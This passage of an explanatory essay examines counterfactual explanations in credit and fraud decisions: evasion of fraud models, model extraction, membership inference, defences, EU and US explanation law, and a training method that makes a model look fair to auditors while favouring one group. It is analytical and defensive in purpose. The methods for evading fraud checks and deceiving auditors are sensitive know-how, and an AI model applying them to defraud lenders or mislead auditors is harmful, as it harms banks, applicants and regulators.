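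Cartella and colleagues tested standard attack software on a fraud model that flagged any application with a risk score above 0.192. Fraud models usually have a cut-off well below 0.5 because fraud is rare, but the software stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, so it failed every time. Once they gave it the right cut-off, all three attacks they tried succeeded on every application. An attacker who doesn't know the cut-off could learn roughly what it is from a counterfactual explanation, because the nearest counterfactual has a score very close to it.

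They then penalised changes to the features that staff would check. The number of such changes across all the applications fell from 592 to 214 for one attack, but only from 554 to 465 and from 159 to 133 for the other two.

Cartella and colleagues also altered 44 fraudulent transactions, using a stand-in model to guide the changes, and submitted them to a fraud detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The test also assumed that the attacker had the training data, which a real fraudster would first have to obtain.

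It is still unclear whether these changes would get past a person. Manual checks can stop attacks on important systems, according to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), but nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility with human judgements, or with one another. The attackers in both experiments also had no explanations, so the results show that evasion is possible on credit and fraud data but not how much easier explanations make it. Oksuz and colleagues leave evasion out of their review. There is better evidence about an earlier step, in which the attacker builds a copy of the model to practise on.

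### Copying a model

Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. People do it to avoid paying for a commercial service or to prepare a further attack. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to study how counterfactuals help. Their attacker submits cases, receives a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a new network on both. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original, a small neural network that predicts income from the Adult census data.

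| What the attacker knows about the training data | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has cases from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how each feature varies, but not how features go together | 86% | 93–94% |
| Doesn't know the distribution | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the design of the original network made little difference. The copy agreed with the original more often when the service returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query, so following Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to offer people several explanations can make a model easier to copy.

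For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on decisions alone. Even with 8,059 cases, it agreed with the original only 81% of the time. This comparison may overstate the value of counterfactuals, because a copy that had learned properly from that many decisions would have been harder to beat. The copy's accuracy was 76.06%, almost exactly the share of people in Adult who earn $50,000 or less, so it may simply have predicted a low income for everyone. The copy trained on a dataset of credit card defaults also seems to have predicted one outcome for everyone.

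In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) made a fairer comparison by giving every copy the same design and training settings. They also found a weakness in the earlier attack. Suppose an attacker submits an otherwise average person whose income is 1 below average, and the bank answers that an income of 0.95 above average would be enough. The real cut-off is 0.9 above average. A copy trained on these two points tends to put its boundary halfway between them, close to average income, so it would approve many people whom the bank refuses.

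In the DualCF method, the attacker submits the counterfactual as a new query and requests a counterfactual for it. The second counterfactual lies just across the boundary, at an income of about 0.85. The midpoint between 0.85 and 0.95 is 0.9, the true cut-off.

For a linear model, Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to build a copy that agrees with the original on every input. Suppose the bank's search goes slightly past the boundary and returns an income of 0.5, loans of −0.25 and pets of 0.5. The counterfactual of that point is 0.3, −0.15 and 0.3, which is equally far from the boundary on the other side. The midpoint lies on the boundary, and the difference between the two points again has the proportions 2 to −1 to 2. The proof assumes that both searches take the shortest Euclidean route and stop at the same distance from the boundary.

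Real models are rarely so simple, so Wang and colleagues also tested small neural networks on two artificial datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices. Copies trained with counterfactuals generally agreed with the original more often than copies trained on decisions alone. DualCF did best with few queries, but its advantage shrank as queries increased, because enough plain decisions also produce a good copy. The comparison appears to count starting cases rather than requests, although DualCF makes two requests for each case. On the real datasets, L1 explanations were less useful than Euclidean ones when queries were few. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because L1 explanations change fewer features.

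DualCF needs a service that explains approvals as well as refusals, and few services do. Wang and colleagues suggest explaining decisions in only one direction as a possible defence. This would hide little in the loan example, because the attacker can get the direction of the weights by comparing the refused applicant with a single counterfactual.

An attacker can recover some kinds of model completely. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), who reconstructed decision trees and random forests exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method. A decision tree divides cases at fixed thresholds, such as an income of 0.9, and the nearest counterfactual lies at one of them. Otto and colleagues (2026) recovered the exact weights of linear classifiers from a small number of queries. Both attacks require precise counterfactuals, so a service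 could make exact recovery harder by rounding its answers or adding noise.

Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac (2021) applied the idea to cybersecurity models, where an attacker who has copied a model would naturally try to evade it next. Oksuz and colleagues report that the pair used counterfactuals to add examples from other classes to the attacker's data, and that the resulting copies were more accurate than copies trained on predictions alone. Kuppa and Le-Khac also used counterfactuals to find out whether a record had been in the training data.

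A copy makes evasion easier because the attacker can search on her own computer. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, needs the model's gradient and up to 200,000 optimiser steps. No bank would process that many applications from one person, and few would publish gradients. With a copy, she can submit only the result of the search, which the original will often misclassify too. She can also reuse the copy for every later fraud until the bank changes its model.

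If most ordinary applicants are far from the boundary, a copy can match 93% of the bank's decisions and still misplace the part of the boundary the attacker needs. Khouna and colleagues therefore also test their copies on points spread evenly over all possible inputs.

### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Counterfactuals may help the attacker because a model's predictions tend to be more confident for cases it was trained on. Those cases often lie further from the decision boundary, so a large distance to the nearest counterfactual is a sign of membership.

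The sign is often weak. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) tested it on several datasets. One of their stronger results was on home equity loans, with counterfactuals from C-CHVAE. The attack identified 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would correctly flag about 51 members and wrongly flag ten non-members. Several results on other datasets were close to guessing.

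*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, February 2026) tests a stronger attack. The attacker trains imitation models on data similar to the real model's training data. Because she knows which records each imitation was trained on, she can train another program to recognise how a model's output differs between records it was trained on and other records. She then applies that program to the real model. In one version, she also uses counterfactuals from the service.

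They also tested differential privacy, a way of adding noise during training so that no single record can have much effect on the model. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of possible models, it guarantees that

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*) + δ

where δ is very small, here 0.00001. A lower ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, one record can change these probabilities by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee means very little.

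The table shows the results for a network that predicts from brain signals whether someone's eyes are open.

| Training | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

Counterfactuals made the attack more accurate at every level of protection, and at ε = 3 they removed all the apparent benefit of differential privacy. The pattern was the same on the other dataset, Wi-Fi signals from inside buildings, where counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 44% to 70% at ε = 3. Differential privacy also reduced the model's own accuracy more on this dataset, from 100% to 75% at ε = 3 and to 40% at ε = 1. It had much less effect on the distance to the counterfactuals and the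 number of features they changed.

The low attack accuracies can mislead, because an attack that is right only 26% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right 74% of the time if its answers were reversed. The attack probably labeled almost everyone a non-member in a test that consisted mostly of members. Counterfactuals may then have raised its accuracy partly by making it label more people as members. On the models with differential privacy, precision, the share of its "member" labels that were right, stayed at 67% to 69%. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't report how many non-members the attack wrongly labeled as members, so it is hard to tell how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

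Differential privacy may also have helped so little because of how the counterfactuals were generated. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation can't weaken a model's differential privacy guarantee if it depends only on that model. But Ezzeddine and colleagues used NICE, which builds each counterfactual from the nearest real case that received the other decision. The noise protects the model, but not the records that NICE uses directly. A bank would have to protect those records too, or use a search that needs only the model.

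Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried training on fewer records, since a model can't leak records it was never trained on. They kept full accuracy on the Wi-Fi data with only 10% of the training records by choosing the most informative ones. This reduces the number of people at risk, but those whose records are still used may be no safer than before.

### Defences and their limits

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an attacker can get hold of an explanation, and each calls for different protection.

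| How the attacker gets the explanation | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | She queries an online loan checker | Less detailed explanations, limits on queries |
| She derives her own | She runs a search using only the model's decisions | Protection for the decisions too |
| She gets someone else's | She steals another applicant's refusal letter | Secure storage, deletion after a set time |
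| She has inside access | She works for the company that trains the model | Restricted access to data and models |
| The owner publishes it | She downloads a simplified version of the whole model | Privacy tests before publication |

All eight counterfactual studies in their review use the first way. The third can be damaging even without a clever attack, because a letter comparing a person's income and debts with the values needed for approval already contains private information.

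Some defences worked well against the attack they were designed for. In a 2024 study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, Fatima Ezzeddine, Omran Ayoub and Silvia Giordano added differential privacy to the program that generates counterfactuals. Attackers who used these counterfactuals to copy the model did little better than attackers who used none. *DeepLeak*, a 2026 study of 15 explanation methods for images, found that trimming, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

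Other defences failed. In one test on image classifiers, adding small distortions to the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Another defence, MemGuard, disguises a model's confidence scores to hide which examples it was trained on, but it left the explanations unprotected. An attack that used them still ranked a random member of the training set above a random non-member about 87% to 89% of the time.

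Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Differential privacy during training, for instance, protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

Switching explanations off isn't a complete defence either, because the three attacks that Cartella and colleagues used need only the model's decisions or scores. An attacker can use these attacks to find her own counterfactuals, but she needs more queries than if the model's explanations were available, so the protection depends on how much each query costs her.

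In most of the experiments, the attacker can query the model easily. Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker can query it about 1,000 invented people, and Wang and colleagues' attacker can also ask why the model approved someone. An online service that charges a small fee per query might allow this. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring would catch the attack, because a few hundred queries can look like normal use and the attacker can spread them over several accounts. A bank's model is much harder to query if the bank checks identity documents and payslips for each application. Even mapping a three-feature model, which takes about 30 refusals and approvals, would then require about 30 convincing false identities.

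## Issuing explanations for high-stakes decisions

A bank in the European Union or the United States often has to explain a refusal, even if it would rather not because it is worried about attackers. The law in both places gives the bank a lot of freedom over what to write and does not require a counterfactual.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, legislation allows it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human involvement and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, because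 the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false and asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

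The Court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't follow them.

The Court added that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court left the question to the national judges, so a counterfactual may be enough without being required. It may also be insufficient. If a bank tells an applicant only that a higher salary would have changed the result, she can't tell that the bank also used the number of pets she has.

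Austrian law had generally denied people access when an answer would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled out such a blanket exception. An organisation that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output, so it helps the bank more than the applicant. Article 15 requires resistance to attacks, including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. This description, like Freiesleben's definition, includes the model's mistake, but it adds the attacker's intention, which he left out.

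Article 86 lets someone seriously harmed by a decision ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that staff make with the system's help. None of the three articles mentions counterfactuals.

Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because technical standards and national supervision were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the two articles apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Orrick's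 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an older model for years without meeting either article.

Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation before then.

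### American credit notices

US lenders have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the main rule, Regulation B, which requires a lender to state its actual reasons and include every principal one. In practice, notices list up to four reasons, such as "length of employment". The lender doesn't have to say whether the applicant's value was too high or too low, or what value would have been enough, so a notice can comply without containing a counterfactual.

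The official commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice matters in the three-feature loan example, where income and declared pets each have a weight of 2 and open loans a weight of −1. An applicant who is average on all three features doesn't score below average on any of them, so the first comparison produces no reasons.

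Comparing her with people who only just passed works better. If the features vary independently and follow normal distributions, these people on average have an income 0.4 above the mean, 0.2 fewer loans and 0.4 more pets, which is exactly the smallest Euclidean change that would get her approved. She scores 0.8 points less than they do on both income and pets, and 0.2 less on loans. Pets therefore tie with income as the main reason, and the bank has to name pets in its explanation. A counterfactual search that held pets fixed would have left that reason out.

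The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published guidance on how these rules apply to algorithms. In 2022 it warned lenders that using a complex model didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons, and in 2023 that they couldn't simply tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both documents as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but Regulation B still applies. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the CFPB didn't question the guidance's analysis or conclusions in its withdrawal notice, so a court could still read the regulation in the same way.

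### Who asks, and what a wrong approval costs

These rules have to work for very different kinds of decision, so in the table a "wrong approval" means any mistaken favourable decision, such as clearing a patient who is ill.

| Setting | Who may ask | Cost of a wrong approval | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | The applicant | An unpaid loan and a borrower in trouble | Income, debts and savings |
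| Payment fraud | The customer or a thief | Someone's stolen money | The amount, time and recipient, at almost no cost |
| Malware detection | A software developer or the malware's author | Possibly thousands of infected computers | Anything in the file that it doesn't need in order to run |
| Medical diagnosis | A doctor or patient | An untreated illness | Some habits, but not age or family history |
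| Bail | The defendant or their lawyer | A missed trial or a new crime | Very little before the hearing |

Credit suits counterfactual explanations best. The bank can check a salary against payslips, and an applicant who pays off debts becomes a better customer.

With payment fraud, advice on how to get a payment through helps thieves but is of little use to honest customers. Someone whose €3,000 payment is blocked wants to prove that the payment is theirs, not to learn that the bank would have let €900 through. The bank can offer a phone call or an identity check without revealing what triggered the alarm. The AI Act also excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. With malware, the developer of a wrongly flagged program can ask for a human review, while only the security company's analysts see the details.

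In medicine, the person asking for an explanation usually wants the same thing as the person giving it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such settings cooperative, in contrast to adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposed interests. If a lower blood reading would have changed a diagnosis, the doctor can repeat the test. But a drug that lowers the reading won't necessarily cure the disease. The explanation can also miss the real cause. Bordt and colleagues imagine an illness caused by smoking and a model that is given the patient's age but not whether they smoke, so its explanation may attribute the illness to age.

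A defendant who asks about a bail decision usually wants to contest it. They can't change their age or past convictions, but they can show that a conviction on the record belongs to someone else. Leaving unchangeable features out of an explanation makes sense for loan advice, but here it would remove what the defendant most needs to see. Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that a counterfactual made up of easy changes can hide that a decision depended on race and make the person believe the result was within their control.

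### The issuer's choices

Bordt and colleagues give loan refusal as an example of an adversarial setting. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge.

A bank explaining a decision can choose from many counterfactuals. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of model. The choice of model gives the bank more freedom. The researchers trained two models on the same data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%, and generated counterfactuals for a typical person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single variable, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. An outsider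 would find it hard to argue that a bank had chosen the wrong model when the alternative was about equally accurate.

A lender can benefit from choosing which counterfactuals to disclose, without lying. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender could tell an applicant what would qualify her for a high-interest loan and leave out what would qualify her for a low-interest one. She might take the first loan without knowing that she could have had a better one.

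Even a well-meaning bank has to make assumptions about the applicant's life. One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two would give the same person different advice. Neither figure shows which change is easier for her. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment resets to zero, and the bank may refuse her again because of a feature it never mentioned. If she stays in her job instead, she could wait too long, because the model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed longer.

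A bank could give a loan applicant better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but she would have to disclose much more about herself. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the explanation is supposed to give her more control over her life. They recommend that decision makers at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients, and studying what people do with the advice.

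Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that explanations of single decisions are trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. An examiner has to query the model to check an explanation, and with that access might as well test the model for discrimination directly. They argue that if the public won't accept the discretion that opaque models allow, the only solution is to forbid them and use models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

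This argument is more convincing for regulators than for applicants. A regulator's tests might show that a bank treats men and women equally but fail to reveal that it recorded one woman's salary wrongly. She would need to know which facts about her affected the decision.

Lawmakers could also reduce the bank's freedom by specifying which kind of counterfactual it has to give. The types that Amgoud and Cooper define could help. Necessary reasons are concise, but they don't always exist. There are always sufficient reasons, though sometimes a very large number of them. Both types are generally intractable to compute, except in restricted cases such as models with only yes-or-no features.

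Another answer is to make the explanation binding. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the bank would have to approve her, even if it had since replaced its model. She could then test the explanation by reapplying, without access to the model. The bank could still choose advice that suits it, but false advice could cost it money by forcing it to approve applicants its model would reject.

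### A model built to pass an audit

An auditor might check whether a bank treats men and women fairly by running a counterfactual search on refused applicants and comparing how much each group would have to change. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that look fair in such a test but still let the owner give one group advice that is much easier to follow.

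They exploit the local minima in which these searches can get stuck. The owner shapes the model so that a search from a person's real data leads to a distant counterfactual, while a search from slightly altered data leads to a close one. The training has two stages:

1. Train the network together with a small change δ. The network has to be accurate, δ has to stay small, and adding δ to the data of refused people in the favoured group should move them close to approval.
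2. Fix δ and continue training the network to minimise

*L* + *C*(favoured, with δ) + (*C*(protected) − *C*(favoured))²

Here *L* is the usual classification loss and *C* is a group's average distance from people's real data to the counterfactuals that the search finds. The second term makes *C* small for the favoured group when the search starts from the altered data. The third makes *C* equal for the two groups when the search starts from the real data, which is what the auditor sees. The bank adds δ only when it writes to the favoured group. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to produce advice that asked for much smaller changes.

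The method was tested with four search algorithms. The table shows the results for a dataset of US communities. The model predicts whether a community has violent crime, and the counterfactual is a change that would get the community classed as low-risk.

| Search | Cost for mostly black communities | Cost for other communities | Cost for other communities with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
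| Version that changes fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Search guided by typical cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

With Wachter and colleagues' search, the changes recommended to the two groups are almost the same size, but adding δ makes those for the favoured group 20 times smaller. The manipulation is harder to hide with DiCE, where an auditor might notice the gap of 7 between the groups. The manipulated models were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so their accuracy would be unlikely to reveal the manipulation.

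On German Credit, where women were the protected group, Slack and colleagues report that δ roughly halved the cost of advice for men. Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. For one search, the costs are 10.51 for women and 13.98 for men, but the table gives the difference as 0.06.

Slack and colleagues also tested defences on the communities data. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but the model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Starting from a completely random point, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, still left an advantage of 4.3 times. Letting the search use fewer features weakened the manipulation with little loss of accuracy. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also made manipulation harder, but lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%.

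The experiments show that a lender could do this, but not that any lender has. The lender would have to know which search the auditor will use, although Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests. They tried the method only on neural networks. An auditor could defeat it by using a search that is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual wherever it starts.

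The manipulation also reveals a gap in Bordt and colleagues' advice to ignore explanations and test the model's decisions. A bank could approve men and women at the same rate and still give men better advice after a refusal. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the letters the bank sent.

### A letter to the salary-and-pets applicant

Suppose the bank has to write to the average applicant, who is 1.8 points short of approval. One standard deviation is €10,000 for salary, one loan for open loans and one pet for pets. As before, repayment depends on income and loans but not on pets. The bank doesn't know this, but it can ask the following questions about each feature.

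| Feature | Does the bank verify it? | Does it plausibly affect repayment? | Should the bank recommend changing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Yes, from payslips | Yes | Yes |
| Open loans | Yes, from a credit register | Yes | Yes |
| Pets | No | No | No |

The smallest change that would get her approved is €4,000 more salary, a fifth of a loan less and two fifths of a pet more. The bank shouldn't recommend getting pets, and a fraction of a pet is impossible. With the number of pets held fixed, the smallest change is €7,200 more salary and about a third of a loan less. She can't close a third of a loan either, so the bank should look for changes she could make, such as €9,000 more salary, or €4,000 more salary and one fewer loan. Either would get her approved and make her able to repay.

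The bank then has to decide how long its offer lasts. A raise takes time, so an offer that expires after a month is of little use. An offer without an end date would bind the bank even if a recession made people with her income much less likely to repay. Twelve months might be a reasonable compromise. The bank should also name the loan amount and interest rate, add a margin so that small changes to its model don't matter, and say what has to stay the same, for example that she takes out no new loans. The bank gives up little by making such a promise, because it wants to lend to people who meet these conditions.

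This letter gives her good advice but omits that the bank counts pets. The omission is fairly harmless for her, since the bank would also refuse her and require the same changes if its model didn't use pets as an input. It matters more for the applicant who earns €9,000 more than average but has half a pet fewer than average. The bank wrongly refuses this second applicant, and if its explanation holds pets fixed, it might advise her to earn another €5,000 when it should have approved her.

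The flaw affects many other people. If the three features vary independently and follow normal distributions, the bank approves about 274 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom 125 default, and refuses 61 who would have repaid. Removing pets from the model corrects all these mistakes, because this invented example has no other source of error. A real bank would gain less, but it would still have reason to treat the nearest counterfactual as evidence of a flaw in its model.

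The bank should therefore remove pets from its model before it sends the letter. It should also review earlier refusals and approve anyone the corrected model accepts. The average applicant's letter then leaves nothing out, because the model uses only salary and loans.

The bank may not have time to replace the model before the letter is due. US lenders generally have 30 days to notify an applicant, and organisations in the EU normally have a month to answer a request under the GDPR. If the old model is still running by then, the bank can name pets as one of the reasons but recommend changes only to salary and loans. Until the model is replaced, staff can review any application that it would approve only because of pets, so that nobody gets approved by inventing one.

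### Fixing the model or withholding the explanation

The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw is easy to exploit and hard to fix. A bank would invite fraud if it told every refused applicant that its model counts pets, while still approving anyone who claimed to have enough of them. If pet owners did repay more often, the bank would probably lose accuracy whether it dropped pets from its model or disclosed that they count. Secrecy can also protect the money a company has invested in its model and the privacy of people whose records appear in an explanation.

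But secrecy leaves the 61 wrongly refused applicants with no way to find out what happened, and a determined attacker can still discover the flaw by trial and error. Secrecy also lets the bank decide which of its mistakes are too dangerous to reveal, and it may find it hard to separate those that would help a fraudster from those that would embarrass it or lead to a lawsuit.

For credit, fixing the model is usually the better choice. A bank that would lose accuracy by dropping pet ownership from its model can ask about savings instead, which it can verify and which probably explain why the pet owners repaid. It might still have good reason to keep the flaw secret for a few weeks while it makes the change, as software companies often do with security flaws, but an indefinite delay would be much harder to justify.

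Fraud and malware detection are different because no fix is permanent. Attackers keep changing their methods, and they can alter most of the information a model can use about a payment or a file. The company has good reason to withhold the details from whoever asks, but someone independent should be able to see them. The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets would suit this well, since an authority or court can examine the details without passing all of them on.

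The risk that defendants will game the system is a poor reason to keep explanations of bail decisions secret. A defendant who learns that an old conviction counted against them can't remove it, but they can check whether it is theirs.
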